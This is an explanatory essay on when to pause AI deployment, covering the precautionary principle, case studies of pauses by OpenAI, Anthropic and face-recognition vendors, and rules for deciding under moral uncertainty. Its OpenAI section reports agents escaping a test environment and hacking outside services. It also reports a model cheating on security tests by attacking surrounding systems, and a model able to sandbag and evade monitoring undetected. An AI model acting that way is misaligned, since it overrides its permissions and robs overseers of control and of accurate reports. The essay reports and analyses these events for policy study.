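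Koh and Sanguanmoo also discuss a March 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. They call the proposal premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and developing them had taught people a great deal. The point about learning supports Gans's view that people learn by use. The absence of significant harm is a weaker reason, since a good outcome does not prove that a risk was worth taking.

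People also have to use the time well. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that can use its computing power to serve customers, build stronger models or do safety research. In one scenario, the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI is 75% at full speed. A policy that puts safety research first cuts this to 8% and gives up 13% of the value of five years of services to customers, even if the research is barely productive enough for the policy to work. These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. Gan also notes that a pause in building new models does not remove the danger from those already in use. Likewise, if the university postponed a safer version of its chatbot, students would keep using the old one.

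### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a policy for cases in which serious harm is possible but unproven. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed on a modest version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when the threatened damage is serious or irreversible. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce something new. A university that followed one would leave the detector off until the supplier had shown that it was safe.

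The main objection is that delay harms people too. Suppose flagging every student would prevent one suicide every three years. A three-month pause would carry roughly a one-in-twelve chance of a death that the detector would have prevented. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each one carries some risk. He suggested that people think the principle gives clear advice only because they notice some risks and overlook others. Staff can easily picture a student humiliated by a wrong flag, but they may never learn which student the detector would have saved.

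Defenders have responded by narrowing the principle. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that people should concentrate on avoiding the worst outcome only when they have little reliable information about probabilities, care relatively little about the extra gains they would give up, and face some realistic outcomes that are unacceptable. The detector does not meet the second condition, because refusing it could mean giving up a chance to save students' lives. If the supplier instead offered to scan the same messages to help the chatbot recommend optional courses, the university would lose little by refusing, and the principle would favour refusal.

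Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) adds a consistency test, under which a precaution must not itself create a threat that the same version of the principle would forbid. If a possible death is enough to rule out the detector, the university has to ask whether leaving it off could also lead to a death. The test removes the paralysis that Sunstein described, but the university then has to compare the two dangers, which requires much of the same evidence as in the worked example.

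Caution also makes sense when the people who decide how fast to deploy bear only some of the risk. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore part of the harm to everyone else. The detector's supplier loses sales during a pause, while students bear most of the harm from a bad launch. This is a good reason not to leave the decision to the supplier, though it doesn't show that waiting is right. It also supports making the supplier pay for the tests, since the supplier knows the software best and will profit if the results are good.

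### Can waiting answer a moral question?

Some moral disputes depend on unknown facts about a system, like the one in the calculations above. If the head of counselling and the students' union disagree about the detector only because they make different predictions about students' trust, a trial could resolve their disagreement. If they would still disagree after seeing the results, a longer trial would not help.

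A pause can be useful even then. Van de Poel argues that moral uncertainty can give people new reasons to reduce the uncertainty before deciding, take extra precautions, develop other options, or choose something they can adjust later. University staff could use the pause to design a compromise, such as combining the opt-in with direct offers of help, which both sides might accept without changing their moral views.

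In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord apply the concept of the value of information to moral inquiry. If more study might change someone's mind about an important choice, the study has value, just as a safety test does. But no test can reveal which moral view is correct. After a month of meetings, a panel may agree because it has found a better argument, or because the objectors got tired and stopped coming.

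The dispute over whether to wait or learn through use arises here too. Doctors and families worked out when to switch off ventilators after hospitals had begun using them, and it was only in 1968 that a Harvard committee proposed a new definition of death based on the brain. People considering the question 20 years earlier would probably have missed some of the most important cases, such as patients whose organs could save someone else.

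But using a technology can change how people judge it. After two years of monitoring, students may stop objecting because they have found it acceptable, or simply because they are used to it. The university should therefore record their objections before a trial begins, so that it can check afterwards whether anyone has answered them.

### Does time to reflect improve ethical choices?

A pause also gives people time to think, which might lead to a better choice even if they learn no new facts. The experimental evidence for this is weak.

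Some early experiments suggested that time to think makes people more honest. Brian Gunia and colleagues reported in 2012 that people who could earn more by lying to a stranger were more likely to tell the truth if they first had to think about the choice for a few minutes. Exchanging messages with someone who raised moral considerations also made them more honest, but a conversation about self-interest did not. In an experiment by Shaul Shalvi and colleagues that year, people rolled a die in private and were paid more for reporting a higher number. Those who had only a few seconds to report appeared to lie more than those who could take their time.

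Ine Van der Cruyssen and colleagues tried twice to reproduce the second result, the effect of time pressure in the die experiment. They registered their plans in advance and reported in 2020 that neither attempt succeeded.

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak had reported the opposite pattern in 2012. People gave more to a common fund when they had to decide quickly, which suggested that reflection makes people more selfish. In 2017, a group of 21 laboratories published an attempt to replicate one of their experiments. The difference in giving between the fast and slow groups was 8.6 percentage points in the original data and almost zero in the new data.

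The replication also showed how such an effect can appear by mistake. About two-thirds of the people told to decide quickly missed the deadline. When the researchers excluded everyone who had broken the time limits, the fast group again seemed more generous, by about ten points. This could easily happen if generous people tend to decide faster, whether or not anyone hurries them. Comparing companies that chose to pause with companies that did not can mislead in the same way, since more careful companies may be more likely to pause.

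Gustav Tinghög and colleagues (2016) studied moral dilemmas as well as generosity. More than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States considered dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Neither time pressure nor a distracting mental task affected their answers.

Hurry may matter more when people have to notice that someone needs help. In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. With so few participants, these percentages are very imprecise.

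None of these experiments closely resembles a pause before a deployment. The participants had seconds or minutes, usually decided alone, and often knew that lying was wrong. A review panel has weeks, can call witnesses, and may not know which answer is right.

How people use a pause probably matters more than how long it lasts. The practitioners in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, for example, looked harder for harms because they had vivid stories to think about. If the university pauses the detector for three months, the panel should therefore use the time to hear from students who have been wrongly reported elsewhere and from families who wish someone had raised the alarm. It should also write down at the start which findings would lead it to turn the detector on.

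## What happened when developers and public bodies paused?

Developers, legislatures and hospitals have held AI systems back several times since 2019, and they have decided when to start again in very different ways. The most detailed public record comes from OpenAI, which halted some of its own work in the summer of 2026.

### OpenAI's pause in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when the agents escaped from the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had underestimated the abilities of the model that escaped and so had not been monitoring it, according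 to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or reach the internet. On 7 August it announced a second problem, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, had done so well in security tests that OpenAI could not rule out a "Critical" level of ability.

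OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines that level. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. The framework tells OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe what the company stopped. The table mentions reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good results.

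| What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or reach the internet | Case by case, once each run met new security controls |
| Some reinforcement learning on models intended for release | After two weeks |
| Work on Astra that fell short of the new security standard | Once it met the standard; many runs were still on hold on 18 August |
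| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | On 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place |

OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, and its framework, though written for exactly this situation, didn't clearly settle whether it should have. A strict reader could object that all development should have stopped until the company had a complete Critical standard. OpenAI could answer that in early August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and that the framework calls only for specifying safeguards, not for building and testing them.

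On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. It also reported better behaviour from Astra. In one test, researchers gave models extremely hard or impossible security tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Astra never tried to cheat, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards.

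OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes this result less reassuring. It reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and had more control over the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so undetected. OpenAI stressed that this happened mostly when testers instructed the model to evade monitoring. But a developer that relies on tests to end a pause needs to know whether a model is hiding something from the testers. Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (2026) reported concern that the design could make future agents harder to monitor too.

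OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Businesses got it first so that they could fix flaws in their systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI initially limited the most advanced security functions to a small group of testers.

### Who could end OpenAI's pause?

OpenAI's own leaders decided when to resume, and no outsider had to agree. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI told the White House about the delay voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

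The company said it wanted stronger evidence of aligned behaviour, meaning that its models do what people intend and stay within their permissions. It did not publish a figure for how much would be enough. AI Lab Watch had already complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the 2025 version did not specify the level of assurance its safeguards had to provide, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

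OpenAI was also rewriting the framework during the pause. In 2025 it had said it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on 18 August OpenAI was still working on the changes. It had good reason to revise the framework, since most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were hypothetical. The changes it announced in August were stricter than its previous practice.

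The timing still gave OpenAI a conflict of interest. The company kept the old definition of Critical, so rewriting the framework did not make it easier for Astra to avoid that label. But the old framework had never specified which safeguards a Critical model would need. OpenAI therefore had to write that standard while it was deciding whether Astra met it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

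Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for other companies. She thought developers should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than delay for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort. He added that how long such efforts last and how strong they are would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

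Forlini pointed out on 18 August that outsiders could not easily judge the new measures without a full account of the attack. On 26 August OpenAI published a report admitting that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It restarted its largest training run two days later, so outsiders had little time to check whether the new measures dealt with the causes.

Several senior safety staff had also left recently. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

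As a lasting result of the pause, OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the models it covers. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, stresses that this is not 20% of OpenAI's total computing use, but still calls it a substantial cost.

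### Releasing a model in stages

OpenAI had held a model back before. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), but released only a version less than a tenth the size because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

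During those nine months, OpenAI and its research partners learned more about GPT-2's risks. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by the time it released the full model.

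Some researchers had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. The lack of observed misuse could mean they were right, but it could equally mean that the delay worked or that misuse went unnoticed. The delay also became less effective in August 2019, when two computer science graduates built a model of the same size with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Anyone determined to have such a model could then get one without OpenAI's help.

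In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws by itself. It gave access to selected companies and open-source groups that maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. In June, Anthropic released a safer version more widely. Its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

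The two cases differ in what other people could do with the extra time. In 2019, a publisher could do little more than run an imperfect detector to protect its readers from convincing fake articles. A company that repairs a flaw in its software permanently removes one way to attack it, so even a short delay has some lasting value. But Anthropic chose which organisations got that advantage, and the rest had to wait for others to fix the software they used.

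### Face recognition and Taser drones

In June 2020, during the protests that followed a police officer's murder of George Floyd, three large technology companies stopped selling face recognition to the police or left the business. They already had evidence of a problem from 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Some American states had also begun to restrict police use of face recognition by law.

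| Who paused | What stopped | What would end the pause | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Sales of general-purpose face recognition | No condition | In 2023 it won a British government contract for a biometrics system that includes face matching |
| Amazon | Police use of its Rekognition software | One year, to give Congress time to act | Amazon extended the halt indefinitely in 2021 |
| Microsoft | Sales to US police departments | A national law grounded in human rights | Congress had not passed one by 2024, when Microsoft added a similar ban for its Azure OpenAI service |
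| California | Face recognition in police body cameras | The end of 2022 | The ban lapsed |
| Virginia | Use by local police without specific permission from the legislature | A new law | In 2022 the legislature allowed it again, with an accuracy requirement |

Microsoft's condition had the advantage that the company could not respond to disappointing sales by declaring it met, but it left the decision to a legislature that might never act. California's ban ended on a fixed date whether or not the technology had improved, while Virginia's legislators at least had to say what they now required of the software. A public body can also stop for good, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, its model for flagging welfare applications.

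The companies' decisions probably had a limited direct effect on policing, because many forces bought from specialist suppliers. In January 2020 police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man, Robert Williams, after a face recognition search with software from one such supplier, DataWorks Plus. The Detroit force could have run the same search even if Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had already stopped selling to the police.

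The scope of a pause can also be unclear. In 2024 FedScoop reported that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Amazon replied that the software has many functions besides recognising faces, and that nothing showed the FBI had broken the moratorium.

Axon suspended its plan for Taser drones in schools in June 2022, three days after announcing it, while the drone was still only an idea. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, promised to consult more widely but gave no date or criteria for resuming. The company had learned that the plan was unpopular, but it could have learned this earlier by listening to its board.

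### The release that did not happen

Nobody can observe what would have happened if these organisations had gone ahead. If OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 in February 2019, people might have flooded the internet with fake articles, or almost nobody might have noticed. If it had continued all its training in July 2026, another group of agents might have escaped. The absence of harm after a pause therefore doesn't show whether the pause prevented harm or there was no danger to begin with.

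The public record is also one-sided. Outsiders mostly hear about pauses that companies announce, and companies have more reason to announce pauses that make them look responsible. Governments can be secretive too. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) sometimes slows unreleased models and that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several. Outsiders don't know which models were affected or why, so they can't count these cases as successes or mistakes.

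Hospitals have partly solved this problem with silent trials, in which a model makes predictions about current patients but the doctors treating them do not see the predictions. Researchers later compare the predictions with what the doctors found. The hospital can therefore observe much of what the model would have done while delaying only its use.

Jethro Kwong and colleagues described a silent trial in 2022. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction. In earlier tests, the model had a 90% chance of ranking a randomly chosen infant with an obstruction above one without. In the silent trial this fell to 50%, no better than chance. The researchers traced the failure to differences in the infants' ages, which kidney was affected, and the format of the images. After they corrected for these, the figure rose to between 85% and 91% in two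 further sets of patients.

Without the silent trial, doctors might have received worthless advice about real children. The trial could not show how doctors would respond to good advice, such as whether they would trust it too much, so a hospital still needs a study in which doctors see the predictions.

The university could try the same thing with its self-harm detector by letting the software score messages without sending any names to the counsellors. It would learn how many students the software flags, but not how many of those flags are correct, because nobody would be assessing the students, whereas doctors examine every infant in a hospital trial anyway. The university would also be holding warnings that no one had read. To run the trial responsibly, it would have to pass any explicit suicide plan to a counsellor immediately and withhold only the less certain scores. Students would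 lose privacy in either case because the software would still read their messages.

### When competitors keep going

A developer that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe", as quoted by Axios.

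Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks.

Some invented figures show when the argument holds. Suppose a careful developer is in the lead and the chance of a disaster is 10%. If it pauses to improve its safeguards and keeps its lead, the chance falls to 8%. If a careless rival overtakes it during the pause, the chance rises to 15%. Let *q* be the probability of being overtaken. Pausing reduces the danger if:

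8 × (1 − *q*) + 15 × *q* < 10, or equivalently *q* < 2/7

The developer should therefore pause if its chance of losing the lead is below about 29%. A two-week pause would rarely be that risky, but one with no end date could be. OpenAI, for example, did not obviously lose its position by pausing. When it released Astra, it said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones. So Anthropic's argument is much stronger against an open-ended promise to stop than against a short halt after an accident.

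The figures also depend on a developer being able to tell which of its rivals are careless. A company will naturally think well of its own safeguards, and if every company reserves the right to continue because the others might, none of them will stop. Chris Painter of METR took the change in policy as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety cited the change and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

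Anthropic says its commitment to safety has not changed. In June it called for a global pause. In August, days before OpenAI disclosed the two-week halt, Anthropic said that following the safeguards in a 186-page report would make a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. A company can consistently support a joint pause while refusing to stop alone, but that position has little practical effect until somebody organises one.

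OpenAI's framework contains a narrower exception for competition. The company may relax its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that a rival has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must first judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. These conditions make it harder to use competition as a general excuse, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them.

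A joint pause would need an agreed trigger and a way to check that everyone had stopped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in August for tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries, and published a proposal in September. According to The Rundown AI, the proposal included no numerical trigger, duration or means of enforcement.

### Withholding findings without a pause

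Developers can also continue their research but withhold the results. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks its researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other affected a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither threatened any system in use, so publishing them warned other cryptographers at little risk to the public.

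In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the public faced no immediate threat. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause in the research.

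According to VandeHei, the Trump administration had asked AI companies to pause this work, and it was unclear whether all of them did. The NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the research. The companies replied that American laboratories are not the only ones working on AI, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If attackers are most likely to learn of a weakness through theft, a pause helps because there is less to steal, but if they are most likely to discover it independently, a pause mainly deprives defenders of a warning. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which makes independent discovery look quite likely, at least for anyone with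 models as strong as theirs.

Secrecy also caused problems. Neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards or said how badly the weaknesses damaged them, so rumours spread that banks were about to become vulnerable (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*). Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week. A US official told the public that "people don't need to hoard food" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

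Organisations could still protect themselves without knowing the details, because newer encryption standards based on different mathematics were already public. The government urged them to adopt these standards faster. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

The two companies gave no date or condition for publishing their findings. They could wait until most important systems have moved to the new standards, but some old equipment will remain in use for years. Attackers may also have already copied encrypted messages, hoping to read them later, and the new standards cannot protect those copies.

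## How should one choose when unsure which moral view is right?

Practitioners who pause to settle the facts may still have to choose without knowing which moral view is right. Catholic theologians debated a version of this problem from the 16th century, and philosophers have proposed several methods for solving it since the 1970s. These methods rest on the assumption that moral uncertainty should affect a person's choice, which some philosophers deny.

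Suppose the university's head of student services knows every relevant fact about the self-harm detector but is unsure between two moral views. On the welfare view, the university should do whatever most improves students' safety and wellbeing. On the privacy view, scanning people's messages wrongs them unless they have freely agreed to it. She has a credence (degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.6 in the welfare view and 0.4 in the privacy view. The table shows each option's choiceworthiness, which is how strongly each view favours it.

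| View | Credence | Flag everyone | Opt-in | Flag no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Privacy | 0.4 | −100 | −10 | 0 |

On the welfare view, the opt-in is more than half as good as flagging everyone. It finds fewer than half as many at-risk students, but it produces fewer wrong flags. On the privacy view, it is a minor wrong, because some students may feel pressured to join.

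Four of the main methods split evenly over this case.

| Method | How it works | Flag everyone | Opt-in | Flag no one | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Use only the likeliest view's scores | 100 | 60 | 0 | Flag everyone |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Weight each view's scores by its credence and add them | 20 | 32 | 0 | Opt-in |
| Borda Rule | Do the same with each view's ranking | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Flag everyone |
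| Equal variance | Give both views' scores the same spread, then weight and add | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0 | Opt-in |

### Following the likeliest view

The simplest method is to act on the moral view one thinks is most likely to be right. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended this method, called My Favourite Theory, in 2014. Many people already follow it when they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to act accordingly. It also doesn't require comparing one view's scores with another's.

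The method's answer can depend on how someone counts the views. Suppose the head of student services realises that the welfare view has two versions, which differ only over how to weigh the safety of students under 18 against that of adults. She finds them equally plausible, so she gives each a credence of 0.3. The privacy view, at 0.4, is now her favourite, so by this method she should flag no one, even though she is still 60% sure that flagging everyone is best.

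Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two versions of a moral view as one only if you are certain they will never disagree about a choice you face. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, reply that this makes matters worse. In their example, someone is 98% sure that benefits to worse-off people matter more, but divides that credence equally among 98 versions of the idea, which disagree about how much more. She also has a 2% credence in utilitarianism, which counts everyone's benefits equally. Utilitarianism is then her favourite view, so she has to follow it even when all 98 versions oppose it.

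An obvious fix is to choose the option most likely to be right, whichever views support it. This method, called My Favourite Option, gives the same result however one divides the views. Someone using it would still flag everyone, because that option has a 60% chance of being right.

Neither method considers how much is at stake on each view. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) illustrates this with the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has a 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has a 30% credence in a view that also counts pigs but not clams, which favours the linguine, and 10% in one that counts all animals, which favours the curry. Her remaining 20% is in a rule that forbids eating pork but permits either of the other dishes.

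My Favourite Theory recommends the pie, and My Favourite Option recommends the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. But if animals matter, far more is at stake than Kira's enjoyment of one meal. A method that accounted for this would probably recommend the curry, because it isn't seriously wrong on any of the views.

### Weighing what is at stake

Ted Lockhart, Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli developed versions of a method that does take stakes into account, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord have given it its fullest defence. It multiplies each view's score for an option by the credence in that view, then adds the results to get the option's expected choiceworthiness:

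- flag everyone: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = 20
- opt-in: 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × (−10) = 32
- flag no one: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0

The opt-in wins although it isn't the best option on either view. MacAskill and colleagues think this is the right result. They describe a doctor who is unsure whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. Two of her options are each right on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems the sensible choice, even though she is certain that it is wrong. A method that always picks an option that is best on some view would never choose it.

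They also argue that people should handle moral uncertainty as they handle uncertainty about facts, where the standard approach is to weight each possibility by its probability. Suppose someone believes it is wrong to eat any animal that counts as a person, but is unsure whether a chicken does. She may not know whether her uncertainty is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

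A person can reasonably assign probabilities to moral views even if moral truths are not a matter of chance and the privacy view, if true, could not have been false. The 1,000th decimal digit of pi is also fixed, but someone who has never worked it out can reasonably pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is a 7.

### How can anyone compare the stakes?

The calculation assumes that a point on the welfare view is worth as much as a point on the privacy view. Suppose the head of student services multiplies all the privacy scores by some number *k*. The ranking on the privacy view stays the same, and so do the relative sizes of the gaps between options. But the expected choiceworthiness of flagging everyone becomes 60 − 40*k*, and that of the opt-in becomes 36 − 4*k*, so her choice depends on *k*:

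- below 2/3, flag everyone
- between 2/3 and 9, use the opt-in
- above 9, flag no one.

If *k* is 1, flagging everyone when the privacy view is true is as serious a mistake as flagging no one when the welfare view is true. Under this method, she should flag no one only if she thinks the first mistake is more than nine times as serious as the second. The opt-in comes out best over a wide range of *k*, so she may not need a precise figure. But she does need some reason to think *k* falls within that range, and neither view provides one.

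Weighing moral theories against each other requires comparing their units of value, a problem Derek Parfit called "fatal" to the whole project. Gustafsson defended My Favourite Theory in 2014 and turned against it in 2022, but still thinks these comparisons look arbitrary. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of two kinds of utilitarianism, one concerned with total wellbeing and the other with average wellbeing. In a world of eight billion people, helping one person by a unit raises the average by only one eight-billionth of a unit. The average view would therefore count for almost nothing if a unit of the total were equated with a unit of the average, natural as that may look.

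MacAskill and colleagues believe that moral views are often comparable. On one proposal, all moral views measure choiceworthiness on a single universal scale, much as rival estimates of a mountain's height all use metres. Gustafsson objects that, with such a scale, there could be two versions of the privacy view that have identical rankings and proportions, but everything matters 100 times as much on one of them. Arguments for privacy don't favour either version, so any division of credence between them would also be arbitrary.

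Someone unsure about *k* might average over the possibilities. Suppose the head of student services thinks there is a 90% chance that *k* is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 100. The average is 10.9, so she should flag no one. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, finds it somewhat plausible that the higher-stakes comparison should dominate in this way, but worries about cases in which someone has very little credence in it.

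The answer also depends on which view's scale she happens to hold fixed. If she instead keeps the privacy scores fixed and divides the welfare scores by 1 or 100, the welfare scores shrink on average to 0.901 of their original size. The opt-in then wins by 28.4 to 14.1, even though her beliefs are the same in both calculations.

### Giving each view an equal say

If nobody can discover the right exchange rate between moral views, a fair rule might set one. Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst options as the same size on every view. In the student-support case, the gap is already 100 on both views, so the opt-in still ranks first.

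Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to equalise the variance, the average squared distance of a view's scores from their mean. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 41.1 for the welfare scores and 45.0 for the privacy scores. Dividing each view's scores by its standard deviation before weighting them has the same effect as setting *k* to 0.91. The opt-in then gets 0.79, flagging everyone 0.57, and flagging no one 0.

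Because the spread depends on which options are on the list, adding a terrible one can change the result. Suppose someone suggests posting the names of all flagged students online, which scores 0 on the welfare view and −1,000 on the privacy view. Nobody would choose it, but it stretches the privacy scores so much that equalising the variance now sets *k* to about 0.10, and the method now picks flagging everyone instead of the opt-in.

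Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a way to fix this by measuring the spread only among serious contenders. An option is not a contender if another is better on at least one view and no worse on any. On the welfare view, flagging no one is as good as posting the names, and on the privacy view it is much better. Posting the names is therefore excluded, and the opt-in again ranks first.

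Equalising the variance does not help when one view holds that the whole decision hardly matters. If someone's only doubt is whether a choice is trivial or a matter of life and death, this method gives both views the same range of scores. With just two options, the method always favours the likelier view, so she would have to treat the choice as trivial if she thought that even slightly more likely.

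Measuring the spread over all possible options, instead of only the available ones, would preserve these differences. But on some views there is no limit to how good an option can be, so the variance has no finite value. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this problem by weighting the possible options differently. Gustafsson agrees with the economist Marcus Pivato that they have not justified the weights.

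### When a view only ranks the options

Some moral views rank actions without scoring them. MacAskill and colleagues think Immanuel Kant's ethics is probably one of these. On this reading, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask whether the first gap is bigger than the second.

For such views they recommend the Borda Rule, from voting theory. It gives an option one point for each option a view ranks below it, multiplies those points by the credence in that view, and adds the results across views. Flagging everyone scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, flagging no one scores 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the opt-in scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.0.

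They support the rule with the case of a judge who is confident that a murder suspect is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. She can convict him, order a retrial, or acquit him.

| View | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 35% | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| A view based on strict duties | 31% | Acquit, retrial, convict |

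My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option would both lead the judge to convict an innocent man. The Borda Rule favours a retrial, which scores 1.34, compared with 0.96 for acquittal and 0.70 for conviction. This seems right, because the judge is certain that a retrial is at least second best.

The Borda Rule does less well in the student-support case because it leaves out the size of the gaps between options. On the privacy view, the step from the opt-in to flagging everyone is nine times as bad as the step from flagging no one to the opt-in. The rule counts the two steps equally, which leaves out the main reason for choosing the opt-in. This would not be a mistake if the privacy view provided only a ranking, because there would be no gaps to count.

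Many people will have some credence both in views that only rank options and in views that score them. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that one procedure could handle both. For example, the head of student services could turn the privacy ranking into points, then give those points and the welfare scores equal variance. Flagging everyone would then beat the opt-in by 1.46 to 1.37. The result changes because she no longer knows that the opt-in is only a minor wrong on the privacy view.

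The Borda Rule's result also depends on which options are listed. Suppose the supplier offers a second, clumsier opt-in form. Fewer at-risk students would complete it, and some students would join by accident, so it ranks just below the original on both views. The original opt-in therefore gains a point on both views, and its score rises to 2.0. Flagging everyone gains a point only on the welfare view, and its score rises to 1.8. Adding the inferior form has changed the winner from flagging everyone to the original opt-in.

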